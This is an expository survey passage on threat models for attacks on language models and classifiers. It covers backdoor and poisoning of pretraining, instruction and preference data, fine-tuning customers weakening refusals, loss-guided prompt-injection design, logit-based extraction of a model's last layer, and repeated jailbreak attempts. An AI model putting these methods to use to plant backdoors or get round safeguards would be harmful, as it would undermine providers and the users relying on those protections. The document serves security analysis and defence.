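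A backdoor needs only a passage in which the trigger comes before the unwanted behaviour. No annotator has to agree that gibberish is the right continuation. This may be partly why backdoors in text do not need elaborate alterations like those Turner and colleagues made to images. Their model did not use the trigger as long as the rest of the image already predicted the label, whereas nothing else in an ordinary document predicts a sudden run of random tokens.

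Attackers control only the text they write. When an attacker comments on someone else's page, the attacker writes the targets within the comment, but the input also includes the article above it. For text below the comment, the comment is part of the input, but someone else writes the targets. This is rarely a problem for the attacker if the trigger and the behaviour both fit in one comment. Synthetic rewriting limits control more, because the words then come from another model.

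The meaning of "clean label" is also unclear for such text. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) keep the term for data that a human labeller would judge correctly labelled, but argue that the vocabulary of classification does not fully suit generative models. A photograph of a frog has a correct label, while most sentences have many acceptable next words. A reader could still check whether a planted text is true or sensible, but web filters mostly don't.

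### Where someone else chooses the target again

After pretraining, control over inputs and control over labels can separate again. Instruction tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, and developers commonly compute the training error only on the answers, so a person who supplies only a prompt writes none of the targets. The WildChat users whose prompts went into Olmo 3 were in much the same position as the malware author, since they supplied the inputs and GPT-4.1, like the analyst, supplied the labels. Such a user still has some influence, because a prompt can ask for an answer with a particular slant and the model may give it. A customer who uploads both prompts and answers to a fine-tuning service controls the targets directly.

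In 2023, Alexander Wan and colleagues studied attacks that poison instruction-tuning data to make a model treat a chosen phrase as positive or negative wherever it appears. They tested the attack both with wrong answers and with answers that were correct for their inputs. The old distinction between wrong and correct labels therefore still applies in instruction tuning, at least for tasks such as judging the tone of a review, where an answer can be plainly wrong.

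Human feedback can reverse the roles. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, and picks the better one. The developer commonly trains a reward model $r$, which scores answers, by reducing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. A malicious rater who picks the worse answer swaps $y_{\text{chosen}}$ and $y_{\text{rejected}}$. This is label flipping, in the same form as for a support vector machine, with a limit $L$ on the number of comparisons that the rater gets to judge.

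In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied an attacker who writes prompts as well as ranking the answers. This lets the attacker put a trigger into the prompts, which a rater who only ranks cannot do. The attacker adds a secret word to prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one, so that the model learns to obey harmful requests whenever the word appears. Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting the reward model took much less poisoned data than getting the backdoor into the final language model. The rater's preferences affect the language model only through the reward model, so control over a preference is weaker than control over an answer that the model trains on directly.

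In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the model writes attempts and a program scores them, often by running tests, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. An outsider who contributes only the task description has little control over the scores, but one who also contributes the tests can decide which attempts get rewarded.

### Whether to keep the parameter

There is a reasonable case for dropping label control from threat models of language models, as NIST's list for generative AI does. In pretraining, nearly every outsider who can add text controls both the inputs and the targets in that text, so label control hardly varies between attackers. The word "label" also suggests a category such as "spam", but the targets used to train language models can be paragraphs or scores.

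But the parameter varies a great deal in later training, and it is easy to restate it as control over the training target. The useful distinction is how the target $y$ comes about once the input $x$ is in place:

| Training | Source of the target | What the outsider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | An analyst or antivirus service | The input |
| Semi-supervised learning | The model's own guess | The input, and indirectly the guess |
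| Images with captions | The caption | Both, or only the image for the buyer of a lapsed domain |
| Next-word prediction | The text itself | Both, within the outsider's own text |
| Donated prompts | Another model's answer | The prompt, and indirectly the answer |
| Ranked answers | A rater's choice | The target, if the outsider is the rater |

An attacker may choose the label $y$ freely, may have to accept $y = o(x)$, where $o$ is another party's judgement of the input $x$, or may face a fixed rule $y = g(x)$. If the rule is as simple as "take the next word", an attacker who controls $x$ also controls $y$. If $o$ is a public antivirus service, the attacker can at least check in advance which label it will give $x$.

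This version is harder to apply, because the person writing the threat model has to know how the developer produces the targets. It also fits reinforcement learning imperfectly, because a score for an attempt is not quite a target. Still, restating the parameter seems better than dropping it, because a defence against altered inputs may do nothing against altered targets. Researchers had earlier recommended bounded kernels, on theoretical grounds, as protection against poisoned data, because they limit how much any one input can influence a support vector machine. Xiao and colleagues found that these kernels did not help against label flipping, which leaves every input unchanged. In some cases the nonlinear classifiers that use them did worse than linear ones, since well-chosen flips can distort a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

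## What a customer of a fine-tuning service controls

A customer of a fine-tuning service assembles the whole fine-tuning dataset, whereas most of the outsiders described so far add a small amount of text to data that someone else assembles. The customer also chooses some of the training settings and can use the resulting model. With closed models such as GPT-4.1 or Gemini, however, the parameters stay on the provider's computers.

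### Which companies still sell it

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. New customers have been unable to train models since 7 May 2026, and since 2 July an organisation can start a training job only if it has used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start one. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on 14 January, so a customer who trains one just before the 6 January cutoff will have it for little more than a week.

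Other companies continue to offer fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini and four open models. It also listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview, and by the end of that month Microsoft (2026) had made it generally available, but only to customers it approves. Microsoft had extended training on GPT-4o for existing customers in February, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* by davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee. It scheduled the GPT-4.1 family for retirement on 14 October 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available in late 2026. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* covers Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and two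 open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B.

The closed models that customers can fine-tune tend to lag behind the newest ones. For example, Microsoft sells fine-tuning of GPT-5, which OpenAI already recommends replacing with a GPT-6.1 model. This limits what an attacker can gain, because the altered model is less capable than the best one available.

### Examples and settings

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer writes both the prompts and the answers. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. A sample job in its guide made ten passes over ten short examples and finished in about 15 minutes.

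The upper limits are much higher. Microsoft accepts files of up to 512 MB. Google Cloud allowed 10 million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models but only 1 GB of data. That is about 100 bytes per example, so most customers would reach the size limit first. These limits apply to a single job. OpenAI and Microsoft let customers fine-tune the same model again in a later job, so a customer can train on more data than one file allows.

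Repeated jobs also give the customer some control over the order of the data. In the Llama experiments described earlier, training on clean examples after the poisoned ones removed nearly all of a backdoor. A customer who wants to keep a backdoor can put the clean examples in an earlier job or leave them out.

The customer can usually set the number of passes through the data (epochs), the number of examples per update (the batch size) and a multiplier for the learning rate. Microsoft also accepts a seed, which makes a job roughly repeatable. Its customers control what the assistant's messages in the training data say, and can also give any of these messages a weight of zero so that the model is not trained to produce it.

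A higher learning rate can greatly reduce the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs. The customer can raise the learning rate, unlike someone who has only slipped examples into the customer's data.

The price of fine-tuning depends mainly on the amount of training. Google Cloud charges for the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of epochs. OpenAI's sample job trained on 1,700 tokens, counting repeats, which would cost less than two cents at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. Microsoft also charges by the hour for hosting a fine-tuned model, even if nobody uses it, so for a very small dataset, hosting may cost more than training.

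### Writing the grader instead of the answers

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead uploads prompts and defines a grader that scores the model's answers during training, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI accepted up to 50,000 training examples but offered this method only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions.

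Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar service, in which customers supply their own prompts and reward functions. OpenAI let customers grade outputs by exact text comparison, text similarity, another model's score or Python code. AWS accepts the customer's own code or a model as the judge. Google Cloud's *Quickstart* shows a job that calls a scoring program hosted by the customer.

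AWS trains with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several answers to the same prompt. If the $k$ answers get scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual form of the method pushes the model towards or away from answer $i$ according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Answers that score above average become more likely, and the others less likely. If every answer scores zero, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. OpenAI warns that a model that always fails at a task can't learn it this way.

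A grader can only reward answers the model produces, which restricts an attacker who wants the model to do something it never does. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker can write the desired answer directly. The restriction is much weaker if the model produces the behaviour even rarely. Google's example job samples 16 answers per prompt. If each answer independently had a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour, about 1.6% of prompts would yield at least one such answer, or roughly 160 in a dataset of 10,000 prompts.

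### Checks on customers and their models

Providers differ in how much they check a customer before allowing training. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that OpenAI initially limited reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organisations but offered supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano to every paying API customer. OpenAI's current 60-day rule probably excludes more attackers than an identity check would, because a new account can't qualify. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who takes over an account that already qualifies.

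Access also varies within a customer's organisation. Microsoft lets people with the ordinary user role train a model, but only people with an owner role can deploy it. A rogue employee may therefore be able to train a harmful model but not deploy it.

When a reinforcement fine-tuning job starts, OpenAI screens the training file. It then tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. A training file can pass the screening and still produce a model that refuses less often.

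The customer can read some of the partly trained model's output before the finished model is tested. During training, OpenAI records the model's answers to the customer's test prompts (up to 1,000) and shows them to the customer.

### The customer as attacker

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a customer could easily weaken a commercial model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on a very small set of harmful examples, at little cost, and the model then complied with many requests it had previously refused. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened refusals, but less.

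Harmless data is the harder problem for a provider, because even a perfect screen of the uploaded file would find nothing to reject. The provider has to test the trained model instead. That experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI has scheduled all fine-tuned versions of that model to shut down in October 2026. The result doesn't show how well newer models keep their refusals.

In 2024, Dillon Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on datasets in which a small share of the examples were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour more readily, although not in every model family. A provider therefore can't assume that a larger model will be safer to offer for fine-tuning.

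### The same poisoning rate, two attackers

When a small share of the examples in a dataset are harmful, the attacker may be a customer who controls all of the data and adds harmless examples, perhaps to get past a screen, or a contributor who slips a few harmful examples into an honest customer's dataset. The poisoning rate might be 1% in both cases, but only the customer chooses the other 99% of the data, and the contributor has to influence the model despite it.

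A contributor might be a contractor who writes training examples or a member of the public. AWS lets customers train on records of their earlier calls to a model, and OpenAI suggests logged data as one source of examples. If a company fine-tunes on conversations from its own chatbot, anyone who talks to the chatbot may write some of the training prompts. They usually won't write the answers, so they have the same limited control over training targets as the WildChat users whose prompts went into Olmo 3.

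| | Customer | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Writes | All prompts, and all answers or the grader | Some prompts, and sometimes their answers |
| Chooses settings | Yes, within the provider's limits | No |
| Sees | Training metrics, then the model's answers | At most, the finished product's answers |
| Can try again | By paying for another job | Only if the company trains again |
| Gets data into training | Unless the provider rejects it | Only if the company also selects it |
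| Faces checks by | The provider | The provider and the company |

Dataset size also affects a malicious contributor and a malicious customer differently. The German backdoor described earlier took 50 to 90 poisoned examples. If a company starts with the 50 examples that OpenAI recommends, a contributor would have to at least double the dataset to plant it, and the company would probably notice. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 90 poisoned ones make up only 0.9% and are much easier to miss. A malicious customer can upload the 90 examples alone.

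The provider's checks may also be less useful against a contributor. None of OpenAI's 13 categories clearly covers a model that, for example, favours one company's products or answers in German after a trigger. The honest customer is better placed to find such behaviour because they know what the model should do. However, their tests are unlikely to include a trigger they don't know about.

### Training loss as an extra output

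Fine-tuning services also return information about the model. At every step, Microsoft reports the training loss, which is the average error over the examples in that step's batch. It also reports the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly. Honest customers use these numbers to tell whether the model is learning or only memorising.

The loss also measures how likely the model was to write the customer's chosen answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it is usually the same next-word error as in pretraining, averaged over the answer:

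$$\ell = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Rearranging this gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = e^{-m\ell}.$$

For example, a loss of 1.38 on a ten-token answer means the model would write that exact answer about once in a million attempts. Someone who could only read the model's answers would need about a million queries to see it once. The loss gives the same information in a single number, for any text the customer chooses.

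An attacker can use the training loss reported by a fine-tuning service to compare inputs. Two versions of a prompt may produce the same visible reply, but the loss can show that one made the attacker's desired answer slightly more likely. In 2025, Andrey Labunets and colleagues used the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service in this way to develop prompt injections against Gemini. The injections targeted users of the ordinary model, so the attacker did not need the fine-tuned one.

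Other reported numbers, such as accuracy, contain less information than the loss. Microsoft gives an example of a batch with six target tokens, of which the model predicts five correctly, for an accuracy of 0.83. Accuracy on six tokens has only seven possible values, so it can convey at most $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits. A loss reported to several decimal places can take many more values. Averaging over a larger batch hides the loss of each example, but the customer usually chooses the batch size.

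A provider could round the loss, report it less often, or average it over more examples. Honest customers would then see less detail about their own training, but they may not need much. OpenAI's example of a saved model has a validation loss of 0.134 and a token accuracy of 0.874, and customers can compare only the last three saved versions. A customer can tell from numbers like these that a model got worse from one epoch to the next.

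### Whether this amounts to model control

NIST's taxonomy counts both fine-tuning APIs and open weights as model control. Somebody who has the original parameters $\theta$ can change them to any $\theta'$, but a fine-tuning customer can reach only

$$\theta' = T(\theta, D, h),$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $h$ the few settings on offer (including the grader, if there is one), and $T$ the provider's training program. The customer doesn't control $T$, and the provider can refuse to run it or withhold the result.

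The training method may restrict $\theta'$ further. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original parameters fixed and adds a correction described by relatively few numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction takes 131,072 numbers, while the matrix itself has about 16.8 million. Google's "adapter size" setting appears to control the same rank, and Google Cloud allowed values up to 16 for most Gemini 2.5 models.

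The customer has far less control over the model's parameters than someone with the weights, but the difference in control over its behaviour is probably much smaller. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation because it makes training cheaper without significantly affecting performance, and Qi and colleagues needed only a small dataset to weaken a model's refusals. When a customer wants a model that refuses less, "model control" describes the result reasonably well.

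It doesn't describe the other attacks well. A contributor has training data control, usually over only a small part of the dataset. A customer who wants the training loss has something closer to query access, with unusually detailed answers. A threat model for a fine-tuning service should therefore list the customer's control over data, settings and graders separately from what the service returns, and state what checks the provider makes before and after training.

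How much a fine-tuning service restricts an attacker, compared with open weights, also depends on the model. Microsoft and AWS both offer fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker who wants to remove that model's refusals has little reason to send training data to a company that might reject it, so a provider's checks matter mostly for models that attackers can't get elsewhere.

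## What an API returns and the recovery of a model's last layer

Output granularity is how much a model returns in each answer, from only a label or text to a score for every possible output. The provider chooses it when designing the API, the interface through which a customer's program reaches a hosted model, and also chooses which settings a caller may adjust.

### From one word to every score

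A language model first computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, the model gives it the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Imagine a tiny model that knows only five words. For the next word after some prompt, different interfaces would return:

| Interface | Answer |
|---|---|
| Text only | fish |
| Top two probabilities | fish 64.1%, cat 23.6% |
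| All probabilities | fish 64.1%, cat 23.6%, bird 8.7%, dog 3.2%, tree 0.4% |
| Logits | fish 4, cat 3, bird 2, dog 1, tree −1 |

The last two rows are almost equivalent, because $\log p_i$ is $z_i$ minus a constant that is the same for every token. If the model samples each token from its probabilities, a caller who sees only text can estimate those probabilities by repeating the prompt, but most tokens in a real vocabulary are too unlikely to ever appear.

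Some interfaces let the caller change these numbers. Temperature divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, so raising it from 1 to 2 would increase the chance of "tree" from 0.4% to 3.6%. A seed makes the random choice repeatable, which helps a caller compare two prompts. Logit bias adds a number to the logit of any token the caller chooses. Microsoft allows values from −100 to 100, and −100 should effectively ban the token.

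### What confidence values gave away

Researchers first studied these outputs on much simpler models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a smaller company. Both services returned a confidence value with each label. For a logistic regression, a simple classifier, an input $x$ with $d$ features gets a confidence $p$ that satisfies

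$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters $w$ and $\beta$, and $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for them. The same approach works for models with more than two classes but takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

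One defence is to return only labels. The attacker must then search for inputs where the label changes, which lie on the boundary between classes. This took about 50 times as many queries for two-class linear models and about 100 times as many for models with more classes. The digit classifier would need 65,000 queries, which would cost only $6.50 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 each, compared with seven cents without the defence.

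Returning only labels mattered more for neural networks, where Tramèr and colleagues then needed an average of 108,200 queries to get copies that agreed with the originals on 98–99% of inputs. They doubted that the attack would cost less than paying for the service honestly.

Other details in an API's answer can also help an attacker. BigML accepted inputs with missing features, and its answers listed the features that its decision tree model had used. This allowed an attacker to explore the tree branch by branch, which cut the number of queries from 31,956 to 7,390 for one public tree that predicted Bitcoin prices.

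### Membership inference with labels only

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has cancer. The usual attack relies on models being more confident about examples they trained on, so several defences distort the confidence values without changing the predicted labels.

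Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, got around these defences by altering the example repeatedly and checking when the label changed. For a two-class logistic regression, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is

$$\frac{1}{\|w\|} \left| \log \frac{p}{1-p} \right|,$$

so an attacker who can estimate the distance has the same information as one who can read $p$. Deep networks have no such exact formula, but the distance still worked as a substitute. On a standard set of small images, the label-only attack did at least as well as one that used confidence values. On other kinds of data it came within four percentage points, with 10,000 queries. MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the confidence values, had little effect on it.

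This evidence comes from small training sets that the models had largely memorised, where membership inference is easiest. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper on label-only attacks, notes that earlier attacks need many queries and identify few members when false alarms are kept low, so returning only labels does restrict the attacker. The defences that Choquette-Choo and colleagues found effective changed the training instead, by adding carefully measured noise (differential privacy) or strongly penalising large parameters.

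### Why the logits reveal the model's width

Large language models are too big and complicated for the equation-solving attack. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the last layer is simple enough to recover from the API's answers alone.

Just before choosing a token, the model has reduced the whole prompt to a hidden vector $v$ of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's width. The last layer multiplies $v$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token:

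$$z = Wv.$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

Suppose the five-word model has a width of two, and its rows for fish, cat, bird, dog and tree are $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Three prompts produce these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | fish | cat | bird | dog | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
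| A | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | (−1, 3) | 2 | −1 | −4 | 3 | −3 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can still notice that row C is twice row B minus row A. The logits for any further prompt will also be some combination of rows A and B, because the model computes every logit from the same two numbers. Each row has five logits, but all the rows lie in one plane. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is two, which is the hidden width.

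For a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts than the model is wide and checks where the rank stops growing. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore computes the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. For five of six open models, Carlini and colleagues found the width to within one dimension. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

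The same data also gives the matrix $W$, up to an unknown factor. If the attacker writes rows A and B as two columns, the result is $WG$, where $G$ is a two-by-two matrix made from the unknown hidden vectors. The attacker cannot determine $G$ from the outputs, because $(WG)(G^{-1}v) = Wv$. A model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}v$ would give exactly the same outputs.

### Probabilities and a bias together

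Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let the caller bias up to 300 tokens.

Suppose the five-word model returns only its top two log-probabilities, and the attacker wants the logit of "tree" after prompt A. Without a bias, "tree" does not appear in the answer. With a bias of 10 its logit becomes 9, and the answer lists "tree" at 99.0% and "fish" at 0.67%. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities of the biased word and of an unbiased reference word, and $B$ is the bias, then

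$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Here that is $5 - 10 = -5$, so "tree" is five below "fish", as in the table. The rest of the attack needs only the logits relative to a reference word. If each answer includes five log-probabilities, one query covers the reference and four other tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

Either feature alone reveals much less. Without a bias, the attacker gets log-probabilities only for tokens that were already likely. If the API accepts a bias but returns no log-probabilities, the attacker sees only which token scores highest and has to adjust the biases until other tokens replace it. Carlini and colleagues' best attack without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they had both features, and recovered the logits less precisely.

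They also considered a much stricter interface, which returns the log-probability of only the top token and allows a bias of only 0 or −1. The attack still works in principle, because lowering one token's logit raises the probability of every other token slightly, including the top one. If the top token starts at 50% and the lowered one at 1%, the top one rises to about 50.3%. For rarer tokens, the change is so small that rounding obscures it, and this version of the attack was much less precise.

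### The models and the bill

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

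OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650 from nearly 6,000 sets of outputs, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, reasoning that corrupted outputs can only make the width look larger and that widths are traditionally powers of two. The second reason is fairly weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two. The guess may still be right, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

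The stolen layer is a small part of the model. If gpt-3.5-turbo had 100,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and about 7 billion parameters, as Finlayson and colleagues think likely, the layer would hold about 6% of them. The attack cannot continue to the next layer, because the steps before the last one are not linear. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical harm from losing this layer, though competitors can get a hint of the model's size from its width.

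### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the vulnerable services in December 2023. Their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited queries that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, which made the attack more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

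Customers noticed OpenAI's change within a day or so. A user in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* found that a bias no longer affected the listed log-probabilities, and that the API now returned up to 20 of them instead of five. The API leaked less about the last layer despite returning more log-probabilities, because an attacker could no longer choose which tokens to get them for.

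Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the high cost of the remaining attack. They estimated that recovering one full set of outputs without log-probabilities would take about 800,000 calls. But once someone has mapped the subspace that a model's outputs lie in, anyone can reuse the map, and each new set takes only about 33,000 calls by the same formula. As far as they knew, removing logit bias altogether would have stopped the attack.

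Other defences don't change the interface. A provider can add noise to the logits, which makes them somewhat less useful, or make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding fake dimensions.

### OpenAI's outputs in late 2026

OpenAI's newest models return much less information than its older ones. OpenAI's API reference still lists log-probabilities as an optional output, but not every model returns them. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user reports that requesting the top 20 log-probabilities works on the older GPT-4.1 nano.

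Most of the restrictions apply to the newer models, which reason before they answer. In August 2025, Microsoft listed temperature, log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Some GPT-5 models let callers switch reasoning off, and users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could then get log-probabilities, though several models returned errors when asked for more than one per token. OpenAI no longer lets callers switch reasoning off for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it recommends for most reasoning work, so log-probabilities are probably unavailable for that model. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, *gpt 6 astra*, a guide from the software vendor LiteLLM, says that OpenAI rejects the temperature setting. *GPT-6 Astra 一覽*, from the reseller CometAPI, says that OpenAI also advises developers to remove requests for top log-probabilities.

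Reasoning hinders last-layer recovery even without these restrictions. The attack combines the answers to thousands of queries that share one hidden vector. If the model writes different hidden reasoning each time, the hidden vector also changes, and the answers can no longer be combined.

The reasoning would be useful to anyone training an imitation of the model, a practice called distillation. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning. Callers can see how many tokens it took and can ask for a summary, though some must verify their organisation first. They can also pass the reasoning from one query to the next in encrypted form, so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI discards it if the caller switches to a less capable model or a different organisation, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

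Some information leaks outside the answer. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker learns nothing from timing, but they cite earlier work in which an attacker running a program on the same server recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers. When OpenAI sends an answer in pieces, it adds random characters by default to even out their sizes, which protects against some attacks that use such leaks. Customers can turn this off if they trust the network, which suggests that OpenAI is guarding against eavesdroppers, who may never send a query.

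### What honest users lose

Developers use logit bias to ban unwanted words, to force answers into a fixed format, and to imitate some effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would still let developers ban words and enforce some formats. Many applications also need confidence values, for example to decide when to pass a case to a person. Tramèr and colleagues suggested rounding these values, since an honest user rarely needs the 16 significant digits that Amazon returned in 2016.

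Auditing is harder to preserve, because an auditor may need the same outputs as a thief. Finlayson and colleagues showed with open models that the subspace of a model's outputs can identify the model. Outputs from one saved version of a small Pythia model fitted only that version, not even the ones saved just before and after it in training. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced update. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. An auditor could also catch a company that sells somebody else's open model as its own, although slight fine-tuning might be enough to avoid detection.

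Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm and that providers need not change their APIs. This is reasonable if the only harm is exposing the last layer, which is of little use to a competitor. The case is weaker when copying is considered, because the probabilities an API returns also help people copy a model's behaviour, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes this cheaper.

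### Whether query access is one capability

NIST's taxonomy treats query access as a single capability that varies in degree. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, instead counts the type of output as part of the attacker's knowledge and the number of queries as a capability. It records both because attacks that use different types of output are hard to compare, even if they use the same number of queries.

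API access is better treated as several capabilities than as one, even though a customer gets them all with one account. Providers switch them on and off separately. According to a user's test in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias and temperature but not requests for log-probabilities. Different attacks also rely on different capabilities. Removing logit bias would have stopped last-layer recovery but done nothing against membership inference, which doesn't use it.

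So query access is better described as several capabilities: what the caller can submit, what the API returns, which settings the caller controls, and how many queries the provider allows. An attacker can often make up for less informative output with more queries, as the label-only attacks did, so limiting one capability does little unless the others are limited too. The last-layer attack also depended on using log-probabilities and logit bias in the same query. A threat model that lists only those two features would describe OpenAI's API both before and after March 2024, so it also has to specify whether the bias changes the log-probabilities that the caller sees.

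## Query budgets, rate limits and copying models through many accounts

A query budget is the number of inputs an attacker may submit to a model. Researchers use it to measure the efficiency of evasion and model-stealing attacks, because attackers who don't have the model itself rely on queries instead.

### Estimating a gradient by asking

An attacker with a model's parameters can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of an image to bring the model closer to a wrong answer. An attacker with only API access has to estimate the gradient by altering the image slightly and observing how the model's scores change. The simplest way is to alter one number at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so raising and then lowering each one takes 301,056 queries for one gradient, and an attack needs many gradients.

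In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues nudged all the numbers at once, in random directions. *Output Randomization* (2021) writes their estimate as

$$g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $u_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ sets the size of the nudge, and $L$ measures how far the model is from the wrong answer the attacker wants. Each direction takes two queries, so 50 directions take 100. The estimate is rough, but it only has to be good enough for a small step before the attacker estimates again. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), this method cut the number of queries by two or three orders of magnitude.

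This attack needs the model's scores. Ilyas and colleagues also considered APIs that return scores for only the top few classes, or only a label. They allowed around ten thousand queries per image with full scores and millions with labels alone. Also in 2018, Wieland Brendel and colleagues published an attack that needs only labels. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the model's answer wrong. A later attack called HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it uses the labels of nearby images to estimate which way the boundary between classes faces.

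*A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that limits on time or money can set the query budget, and that some services lock out customers who query too often. Papers that set query budgets mostly count every query equally and assume that nobody notices thousands of nearly identical images.

### Trying the same thing again

Attacks on language models often skip the gradient. The attacker sends a request, gets a refusal and tries again with different wording. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

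$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
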